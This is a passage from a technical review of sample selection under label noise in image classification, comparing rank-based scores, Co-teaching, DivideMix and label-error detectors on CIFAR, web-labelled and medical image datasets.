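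| Image labelled "cat" | Ranks under three proxies | Rank disagreement | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Curled-up cat | 0.80, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled dog | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Mislabelled dog, hard for two proxies only | 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.14 |

Both scores keep the curled-up cat and reject the typical mislabelled dog. The last dog passes the disagreement cut-off but not the TRV cut-off.

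The scores need to be computed from ranks rather than raw losses. Suppose three proxies give a flipped example losses of 8, 10 and 12. The variance of these losses is large, but the example is among the hardest for all three proxies, so its rank hardly changes. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the raw losses to select a quarter of CIFAR-10, 53% of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 7% when they used the variance of the ranks.

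#### Why sampling and pruning need different scores

TRV equals rank disagreement plus a remainder, the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over the proxies. Because the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the remainder averages about 1/6 over any dataset. Rank disagreement averaged only about 0.014 in the hardest CIFAR-10 test.

On flipped examples, disagreement averaged 0.006 and the remainder averaged 0.12. Their disagreement was about 0.44 times the average for the whole dataset, and the remainder raised this ratio to 0.69 for TRV. By the visit formula, disagreement is the better score for sampling because it leads to fewer draws of flipped examples than TRV does.

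Pruning depends only on which examples rank highest. About a quarter of the flipped examples, such as the last dog in the table, were outside the hardest fifth under exactly one proxy. Disagreement kept roughly a tenth of these, and TRV kept at most one. When each method kept a quarter of the dataset, 3.6% of the labels TRV kept were therefore wrong, compared with 7.2% for disagreement. TRV's AUROC was 0.18, below the 0.1875 that guarantees a subset at least as clean as a random one. Disagreement's was 0.25, for which the theorem is inconclusive.

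Horváth and colleagues also prove that both scores separate flipped from clean examples when there are many proxies. For 50,000 images, the guarantee needs at least 465 proxies even under the most favourable assumptions, so it does not cover the three they used, for which the evidence is experimental.

#### Results for pruning

The table gives test accuracy after keeping a quarter of the training set. "Hardest flipped" means that the flipped labels are on the images with the largest gradients. The fifth column shows the share of wrong labels among the images kept.

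| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 10% uniform | CIFAR-10, 25% hardest flipped | Wrong labels kept | CIFAR-100, 25% hardest flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 25% | 51.5% |
| Highest EL2N | 83.6% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Most forgotten | 87.4% | 82.2% | 72.4% | 30% | 61.9% |
| Highest AUM | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 53.3% |
| Rank disagreement | 87.3% | 86.0% | 81.9% | 7% | 61.0% |
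| TRV | 86.4% | 87.1% | 85.9% | 4% | 61.6% |

TRV did best on noisy CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on clean data. On CIFAR-100 with 25% noise, the forgetting score did as well as TRV. AUM kept almost no wrong labels but scored 6 points below TRV on CIFAR-10 in the hardest test, because the images it keeps are mostly easy. Selecting by DivideMix's clean probability gave the cleanest subset but only 77.4% accuracy.

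#### Results for sampling

The rank-disagreement sampler trains on all examples and weights them to compensate for how often it draws each one. The next table compares it with uniform sampling on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the result of uniform sampling at its best epoch, chosen on the test set, which is the best that early stopping could achieve.

| Labels | Uniform, final | Uniform, best epoch | Rank disagreement, final | Flipped labels fitted, uniform | Flipped labels fitted, disagreement |
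|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 93.8% | 92.5% | – | – |
| 10% uniform | 87.8% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 60% | 8% |
| 25% uniform | 77.7% | 84.8% | 87.0% | 56% | 9% |
| 10% hardest flipped | 86.6% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 97% | 17% |
| 25% hardest flipped | 74.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 94% | 15% |

Sampling by rank disagreement cut the share of flipped labels fitted by 83% to 87%. It beat uniform sampling by 2.6 to 9.6 points at the end of training, but beat uniform sampling's best epoch by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. On clean labels it scored 1.2 points lower. Training the proxies adds 2% to 4% to the computation. DivideMix reached 84.8% in the hardest test, about the same as the sampler, but took 4.8 times as long.

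The compensating weights leave the average update unchanged, so Horváth and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the limited length of training. Flipped examples on which the proxies agree are drawn about 11 times less often, each time with a weight 11 times as large, and the many steps on clean examples in between undo their effect. In support, they compare two samplers that drew flipped examples equally often. The one based on TRV ended at 76.0%, and the one based on rank disagreement with ξ = 1 ended at 76.1%.

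That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the two samplers also had nearly equal average weights, at 1.2 and 1.3, and larger weights make the gradient noisier. The standard sampler, with ξ = 0.1, has an average weight of 2.8. The added noise may hinder memorisation, as random weights did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The results of gradient-norm sampling under uniform flips also suggest this, since it drew flipped examples far more often than uniform sampling did, yet the network still fitted very few of them.

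Large weights also make the start of training unstable. With a smoothing constant of ξ = 0.03, weights can reach 34, and one run in three collapsed. Two further runs collapsed at ξ = 0.1 in harder settings. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs prevented these collapses at ξ = 0.1 and lowered results by at most half a point.

#### A test on human labels

Horváth and colleagues also used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from three human annotators per image. In the majority-vote labels, 9.0% are wrong. The "worst" labels use a wrong annotation whenever an image has one, and 40.2% are wrong. Before training any of the final networks, they measured the scores' AUROC and recorded their predictions that EL2N would do worse than a random quarter, that TRV would do better, and that sampling by rank disagreement would beat uniform sampling. All three predictions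 held for both sets of labels.

| Method | Majority vote, 9% wrong | Worst label, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| Quarter with highest EL2N | 48.0% | 5.4% |
| Quarter with highest AUM | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Quarter with highest rank disagreement | 84.3% | 71.4% |
| Quarter with highest TRV | 86.5% | 66.8% |
| All images, uniform sampling | 88.7% | 63.7% |
| All images, sampling by rank disagreement | 89.2% | 76.1% |

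EL2N scored 5.4%, below chance, because annotators tend to confuse the same classes. Of the labels it kept, 92% were wrong, and the network learned these consistent errors. TRV also did worse than rank disagreement on the worst labels, although it did better in every result with synthetic noise at 25%. The AUROC measured in advance was an early sign of this, at 0.38 for disagreement and 0.41 for TRV.

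At 40% noise, the simpler alternatives did well. Selecting a quarter of the examples by AUM worked better than selecting them by either rank score. Uniform sampling reached 77.0% at its best epoch, slightly above the 76.1% from sampling by rank disagreement.

#### When the rank scores fail

The scores work only if flipped labels are hard for the proxies. Horváth and colleagues require a proxy's loss to have an AUROC of at least 0.75. The labels in Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, seem to be ambiguous more often than plainly wrong. Keeping half of the set by rank disagreement gave 82.9%, about the same as the 82.7% from random choice, while TRV gave 81.4%, AUM 77.8% and EL2N 74.2%.

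The scores must also be taken before the proxies memorise wrong labels. With eight proxies in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the labels kept by rank disagreement were wrong when the scores came from epoch 20. At epoch 100, 32% were wrong, which is worse than the 25% expected from random choice. Adding proxies usually helps, but it makes the selection worse once memorisation has started.

Neither score distinguishes examples that are hard for every proxy from examples that are easy for every proxy. For example, average ranks of 0.02 and 0.98 give the same TRV. This doesn't matter when the rule keeps only a small part of the data, because it leaves out both groups, but a rule that keeps three quarters has to include some of these examples. When three quarters of the data was kept and the hardest images had 40% label noise, TRV reached 71.1% and AUM 77.7%. When half of the labels were wrong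 and the rule kept a quarter of the data, rank disagreement was 5.7 points below random selection and TRV was 7.5 points above it.

A practitioner can check some of these conditions without knowing the true labels. Horváth and colleagues flag an example when every proxy gives its label a probability below one half. At 25% noise this flagged 23% of the dataset. Of the flagged examples, 88% were flipped, and they made up 80% of all flipped examples. Treating the flagged examples as the mislabelled ones put the scores in the right order, but it made the rank scores look better than they were. The estimated AUROC of rank disagreement was 0.17, below the threshold that guarantees a subset at least as clean as a random one, but the true value was 0.25, above the threshold.

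## Sample selection on human and web labelling errors

Almost all the experiments described so far used labels that a program had flipped at random, without regard to the image. People mostly confuse images that look alike, and a web search can return pictures that belong to none of the classes. On such errors, selection methods often lose much of their advantage over ordinary training, and in some tests they do worse.

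### Datasets with real errors

To measure the noise rate of a real dataset, researchers need a second, more reliable set of labels for at least some of the images.

| Dataset | Images | Source of the labels | Share of wrong labels | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | Three annotators per image | 9.0% (majority vote), 40.2% (worst label) | Original CIFAR-10 labels |
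| Clothing1M | Over 1 million, 14 classes | Text next to the photo | 38.3% | Training images that also have a checked label |
| Food-101N | 310,000, 101 dishes | Web search | 18.5% | Human checks of whether a label is right |
| WebVision | 2.4 million, 1,000 classes | Web search | Not known accurately | – |

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which give CIFAR images new labels that can be compared with the originals image by image. The original labels also contain some mistakes, so strictly speaking, the noise rates measure disagreement between the two sets of labels.

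*CleanNet* (2017) introduced Food-101N, whose photos come from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor. According to *Product Image Recognition with Guidance Learning and Noisy Supervision* (2019), people checked about 60,000 of them. The checks record whether a label is right, but not the correct dish when it is wrong. *WebVision Database* (2017) describes images collected by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 concepts in the ImageNet benchmark. Researchers can therefore test on ImageNet's cleaner images, but they can't count the wrong training labels.

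### Web errors harm ordinary training less than random flips

None of these datasets lets a researcher vary the noise rate while keeping everything else the same. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced the first benchmark that does this with real errors. According to *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020), the team searched the web for the class names of two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (general objects) and Stanford Cars (car models). Three to five people then checked the label of each of nearly 213,000 images. The team replaced up to 80% of the clean training images with wrongly labelled ones.

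The web errors differed from random flips in several ways. Mislabelled images tended to resemble correctly labelled ones. Some images were more likely than others to be mislabelled. For example, people confuse a Honda Civic with a Honda Accord more often from the side than from the front. Other images belonged to no class in the dataset, such as the flies that turned up in a search for "ladybug".

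On Stanford Cars with 60% wrong labels, a network reached 66% accuracy with web errors and 9% with random flips. Jiang and Yang found the same pattern on both datasets they tested, whether they trained from scratch or fine-tuned a pretrained network. One probable reason is that the network learns little that is false about the other classes from a web error such as a fly labelled "ladybug", while a random flip labels one car model as another.

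Jiang and Yang found that networks trained on web errors may not learn the correct patterns before the errors, at least when the classes are as similar as car models. The small-loss rule and early stopping both depend on the network learning the correct patterns first. They concluded that web errors do less harm than random flips but are harder for robust training methods to handle.

MentorMix gives each example in a batch a weight based on its loss. It then picks a partner for each example, favouring those with high weights, and trains on a blend of the two images and their labels. On WebVision it beat the best earlier method by about 3 points.

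The warning about early stopping doesn't apply to all real labelling errors. In Horváth and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10N with the worst labels, ordinary training lost about 13 points after its best epoch.

### Why errors that depend on the image defeat the small-loss rule

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cats, 100 of which resemble dogs. In one version of the dataset, a program relabels 60 randomly chosen cats as "dog". In another, annotators label 60 of the 100 dog-like cats "dog" and label every other cat correctly. In both versions, 6% of the labels are wrong. The table shows the losses on dog-like cats for a network that has learned only how often each kind of cat gets each label.

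| Source of the errors | Loss with the correct label | Loss with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| Annotators | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Wrong labels stand out when they come from random flips, but the annotators' errors give 60% of the dog-like cats the label "dog", so the network learns to classify such animals as dogs. The small-loss rule then drops the 40 correctly labelled cats before any of the 60 mislabelled ones. Real dogs in the dataset would make the network even more likely to classify these cats as dogs.

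Under random flips, sample selection can work as long as the correct label is the most common one in each class. When errors depend on the image, the correct label has to be the most common one in every group of similar images. Where it isn't, a second network doesn't help, because it learns the same error from the same data. Weighting by closeness to the decision threshold doesn't help either, because p(1 − p) is the same for the correct and the wrong labels (0.24 when their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6).

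In milder cases, tracking the loss for longer can help. *Beyond Loss Values* found that hard clean examples and mislabelled ones had nearly indistinguishable losses early in training. The losses of the hard clean examples then fell steadily, while those of the mislabelled examples changed more erratically. The dog-like cats would not show this difference, because the network would fit their wrong labels first.

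Sun and colleagues add that images outside the class list also have high losses, so a high loss can come from a hard image, a wrong label or an image that fits none of the labels.

### Rare classes in medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical image datasets. They trained a 50-layer network three times in each setting and reported test accuracy at the best epoch, over the last few epochs, and at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels.

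For four of the datasets, they simulated errors that depend on the image. They trained a classifier on clean images and used its probabilities to choose the wrong label, so a mislabelled image tends to get the label of a class it resembles. Each image's chance of being mislabelled is a random number close to the noise rate, however ambiguous the image. These errors are probably easier to handle than real annotation errors, which are more common on ambiguous images.

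The next table shows accuracy over the last epochs on two of these datasets. PathMNIST contains images of bowel tissue in nine classes of similar size. DermaMNIST contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. CDR restricts updates to the parameters that seem to matter for clean labels. CoDis selects likely clean examples on which two networks give very different probabilities. DISC sets a separate confidence threshold for each example and relabels some of the examples it rejects.

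| Method | PathMNIST, 20% | PathMNIST, 50% | DermaMNIST, 20% | DermaMNIST, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| CDR | 89.3% | 59.1% | 82.0% | 57.8% |
| Co-teaching | 90.5% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.3% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 61.2% |
| CoDis | 87.6% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| JoCoR | 82.6% | 54.5% | 71.8% | 53.7% |
| DISC | 88.0% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 68.2% |
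| DivideMix | 90.3% | 82.4% | 66.7% | 66.9% |

On PathMNIST at 50% noise, Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 30 points. On DermaMNIST at 20% noise, all six methods that select examples did worse than ordinary training. Most of them beat it at 50% noise, but the overall scores are misleading because about 67% of the DermaMNIST images show ordinary moles, so a network that calls every lesion a mole would score about that much. DivideMix scored almost exactly 67% at both noise rates, which suggests that it learned little more than to predict the most common class.

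(Ma and colleagues also tested 90% noise, and every method failed. With nine classes and flips to wrong classes only, that is just above the 89% limit for symmetric noise.)

#### What Co-teaching and DISC threw away

Ma and colleagues then examined which clean examples the methods kept on DermaMNIST at 20% noise. Class 5 is moles, and classes 3 and 6 are the rarest, each with just over 1% of the images.

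| Class | Co-teaching | DISC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps almost all clean examples | Keeps almost all clean examples |
| 3 | Keeps none from early in training, 0% accuracy | Keeps none from early in training |
| 6 | Keeps none from early in training, 0% accuracy | Keeps fewer clean examples as training goes on |
| Others | Keeps most clean examples, along with many flipped ones | Keeps fewer clean examples as training goes on |

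Clean examples in classes 3 and 6 had higher losses than most flipped examples, so Co-teaching treated them as flipped. Class frequency alone can produce this result. If 70% of the labels name a common class and 1% name a rare one, a network that cannot yet tell the classes apart gives every image roughly these probabilities. A label naming the common class has a loss of about 0.36 and a label naming the rare class has a loss of about 4.6, whether the labels are right or wrong.

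At a 20% noise rate, Co-teaching drops two or three of the 128 examples in each batch during the first epoch. A batch contains only about one example with the rare label, so even this low drop rate can exclude the whole class. The network then never trains on the class, so its examples keep high losses and Co-teaching keeps dropping them. Images of other lesions that are wrongly labelled as moles have low losses and stay in training.

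Ma and colleagues explain DISC's failure a little differently. The network fits some wrong labels early, which lowers its confidence in the correct labels until that confidence falls below the threshold. DISC still had the highest accuracy on moles, because it relabelled those whose labels had been flipped.

To check that unequal class sizes were the cause, they removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. At 20% noise, Co-teaching (87.6%) and DISC (88.2%) still beat ordinary training (82.5%) overall, but both methods did worse than it on the rare classes. On the original PathMNIST, both had beaten it in every class.

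#### Errors made by clinicians and software

The other three datasets have real labelling errors. DRTiD has 3,100 photographs of the retina. Community health workers graded them for diabetic eye disease, and experts graded them again. Kaggle DR+ is a larger dataset of the same kind. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. SCE, the symmetric cross-entropy loss, does not select examples. MedSSL is Ma and colleagues' modification of the semi-supervised methods DISC and DivideMix.

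| Method | DRTiD, best epoch | DRTiD, last epochs | Kaggle DR+, best epoch | Kaggle DR+, last epochs | CheXpert, best epoch | CheXpert, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.5% | 46.4% | 70.7% | 65.6% | 43.1% | 37.1% |
| SCE | 58.9% | 56.0% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 49.0% | 40.5% |
| Co-teaching | 48.2% | 38.3% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| DISC | 48.2% | 45.2% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 40.2% | 31.4% |
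| DivideMix | 53.6% | 41.1% | 67.4% | 54.0% | 33.6% | 21.2% |
| DISC with MedSSL | 62.6% | 57.2% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 45.0% | 40.7% |

At its best epoch, each of the six selection-based methods did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. On the retinal photographs, DISC recognised healthy eyes but almost no diseased ones. On DRTiD, Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the first three grades but failed completely on the last two, severe and proliferative disease, which affect the patients a screening programme most needs to find.

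Early stopping did better than sample selection on DRTiD. Ordinary training reached 59.4% when the epoch was chosen using noisy validation labels, which beat every unmodified selection method even at that method's best epoch. It also slightly beat DISC with MedSSL, which reached 58.2% when its epoch was chosen the same way.

MedSSL replaces DivideMix's penalty on confident predictions during warm-up with label smoothing, because the penalty delays learning of the rare classes. It also adds a noise-robust loss term and gives each class its own threshold:

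λₖ = λ_head − (λ_head − λ_tail) · αₖ

where αₖ is 0 for the smallest class and close to 1 for the largest, on a logarithmic scale. As printed, the formula gives the threshold meant for common classes (λ_head) to the rarest class, so the two names are probably the wrong way round. MedSSL raised DISC's final accuracy on DRTiD by 12 points, but Ma and colleagues report no test of the separate changes, so the gain can't be credited to the class thresholds alone.

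### Detecting real mistakes

Selection methods score labels to find suspicious ones, then train on the rest. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested only the scoring step in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. They describe each scoring method by three choices: how it measures disagreement between the network and the label, how it combines measurements across epochs, and whether the network trained on the example it is scoring.

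Every detector flags a share of examples equal to the noise rate and is scored by the share of wrong labels it misses. If 4,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the detector's 4,000 flags include 3,500 of them, it misses 500, or 12.5%. The other 500 flags fall on clean examples, so 12.5% of its flags are also false alarms.

The table gives the share of wrong labels missed. The networks have 9 layers for CIFAR, 18 for Clothing1M and 34 for Food-101N.

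| Detector | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pair | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 50% | 80% | 91% | 60% | 62% | 81% |
| Loss at the last epoch | 8.5% | 13.3% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Average loss | 6.0% | 15.6% | 26.3% | 17.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% |
| Average margin (AUM) | 5.6% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
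| Share of epochs with another prediction | 5.9% | 5.6% | 23.8% | 12.8% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Loss of the average probabilities | 5.9% | 8.1% | 25.2% | 15.4% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Margin of the average probabilities | 5.7% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Confident learning, cross-validated | 9.3% | 33.1% | 29.5% | 16.9% | 33.1% | 44.5% |

Human errors are harder to detect than symmetric flips. Detection by the loss at the last epoch missed 9.0% of the wrong labels at 20% symmetric noise and 8.5% at 50%, but 15.8% of the wrong labels in the worst human label set, which has a noise rate between those two. On Clothing1M, even the best detector missed 28.4% of the wrong labels. If experts corrected every label it flagged, the noise rate would fall from 38.3% to about 10.9%.

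Pickler and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities over all epochs and then computing the margin. This detector was best or close to best on every image dataset. Averaging the loss itself did not always help in their experiments. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the average loss did worse than the loss at the last epoch.

One likely reason is that a single bad epoch can dominate an average loss. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.9 in nine epochs and 0.001 in one. Its average loss is 0.79, the same as that of a label with a probability of about 0.46 in all ten. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.81, which corresponds to a loss of 0.21, so the first label now looks less suspicious than the second.

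The margin adds information about the strongest competing class that the loss does not contain. This probably explains why the margin helps most under pair noise and on human labels, where images tend to be confused with only a few classes.

Confident learning estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, and the version in the table scores each example with a network that never trained on it. This cross-validation should keep memorisation from hiding wrong labels, but it brought no consistent gain. On the four real sets of labels, AUM missed fewer wrong labels without cross-validation than with it. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each network performs worse because it has less training data, and that scores from different networks may not be comparable. They chose the number of epochs with a noisy validation set, which probably already limited memorisation.

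One class of Clothing1M had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better on it than flagging labels at random. The wrong labels form the pattern in that class, as with the dog-like cats.

### How many hard clean examples survive

The share of wrong labels a detector misses doesn't show which clean examples it wrongly rejects. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, measured this on photographs of food with accompanying text. They simulated annotators who see the photo, the text or both, and whose mistakes depend on a trained classifier's uncertainty. Half of the labels were wrong. After ten warm-up epochs, they counted a correctly labelled example as hard if its loss was above the median of the whole training set. Hard examples made up 11.04% of the clean ones.

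REFINE selects examples using features rather than the loss. It computes these features from the image, the text and both combined. For each class and each kind of feature, it finds a direction along which examples with that label score highly and examples with other labels don't. It keeps an example if the example's label scores highest in at least one kind of feature that the method treats as reliable for that class.

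REFINE kept 55.93% of the hard clean examples. Of these, 91.88% were selected using only one kind of feature, mostly the image alone or the text alone. A correctly labelled example can therefore be hard for the whole network but still recognisable from its caption.

If the small-loss rule selected the half of the training set with the lowest losses, it would miss all of these examples and keep the other 88.96% of the clean ones. Its label precision would also be 88.96%, because half of all labels are correct. REFINE's reported precision was 88.1% and its recall 92.1%, although these figures may come from a later epoch. The comparison suggests that REFINE recovers many hard examples but also loses some easy ones, so its recall is only about 3 points higher.

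With these simulated errors, REFINE reached 85.1% test accuracy, ordinary training 82.1% and AUM selection 79.8%. On a set of sound recordings with real labelling errors, REFINE had almost no advantage over ordinary training (61.0% against 60.4%), and both figures varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

### What carries over from random flips

With random flips, researchers know which labels are wrong and can change the noise rate without changing the images. Random flips are therefore well suited to studying when networks memorise and how a selection rule responds to more noise. They are less reliable for predicting gains on real data. For example, RHO-LOSS beat random selection by 6 points on CIFAR-10 with 10% random flips but by only 2 points on Clothing1M.

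Some comparisons between methods carry over from random flips to human errors. Li and colleagues report that adding XMix to DivideMix or ProMix selected noticeably more clean examples on CIFAR-10N, as it had with random flips. Whether a comparison carries over can also depend on the type of flip. Among the detectors above, averaging the loss over epochs beat using the last epoch's loss under symmetric noise, but did worse under pair noise and on the worst human labels. Pair noise therefore seems a better stand-in for human confusion than symmetric noise, at least on CIFAR-10.

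Standard random-flip benchmarks can't show the loss of rare classes, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class. When Xia and colleagues shrank five MNIST classes and applied random flips, the earlier selection methods kept almost no examples of those classes. Random-flip benchmarks therefore often miss this loss because their classes are equal in size, not because their label errors are random. Neither kind of flip adds images that belong to none of the classes.

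In random-flip tests, methods that need the noise rate are usually given its exact value. A practitioner can estimate the rate by having experts check a random sample. If 80 of 400 labels are wrong, the rate is about 20%, give or take 4 points. This overall rate may not show which classes selection will fail on. In Clothing1M, 38.3% of labels are wrong overall, but one class has 89% wrong labels, and a sample of 400 would contain only a handful of its images.
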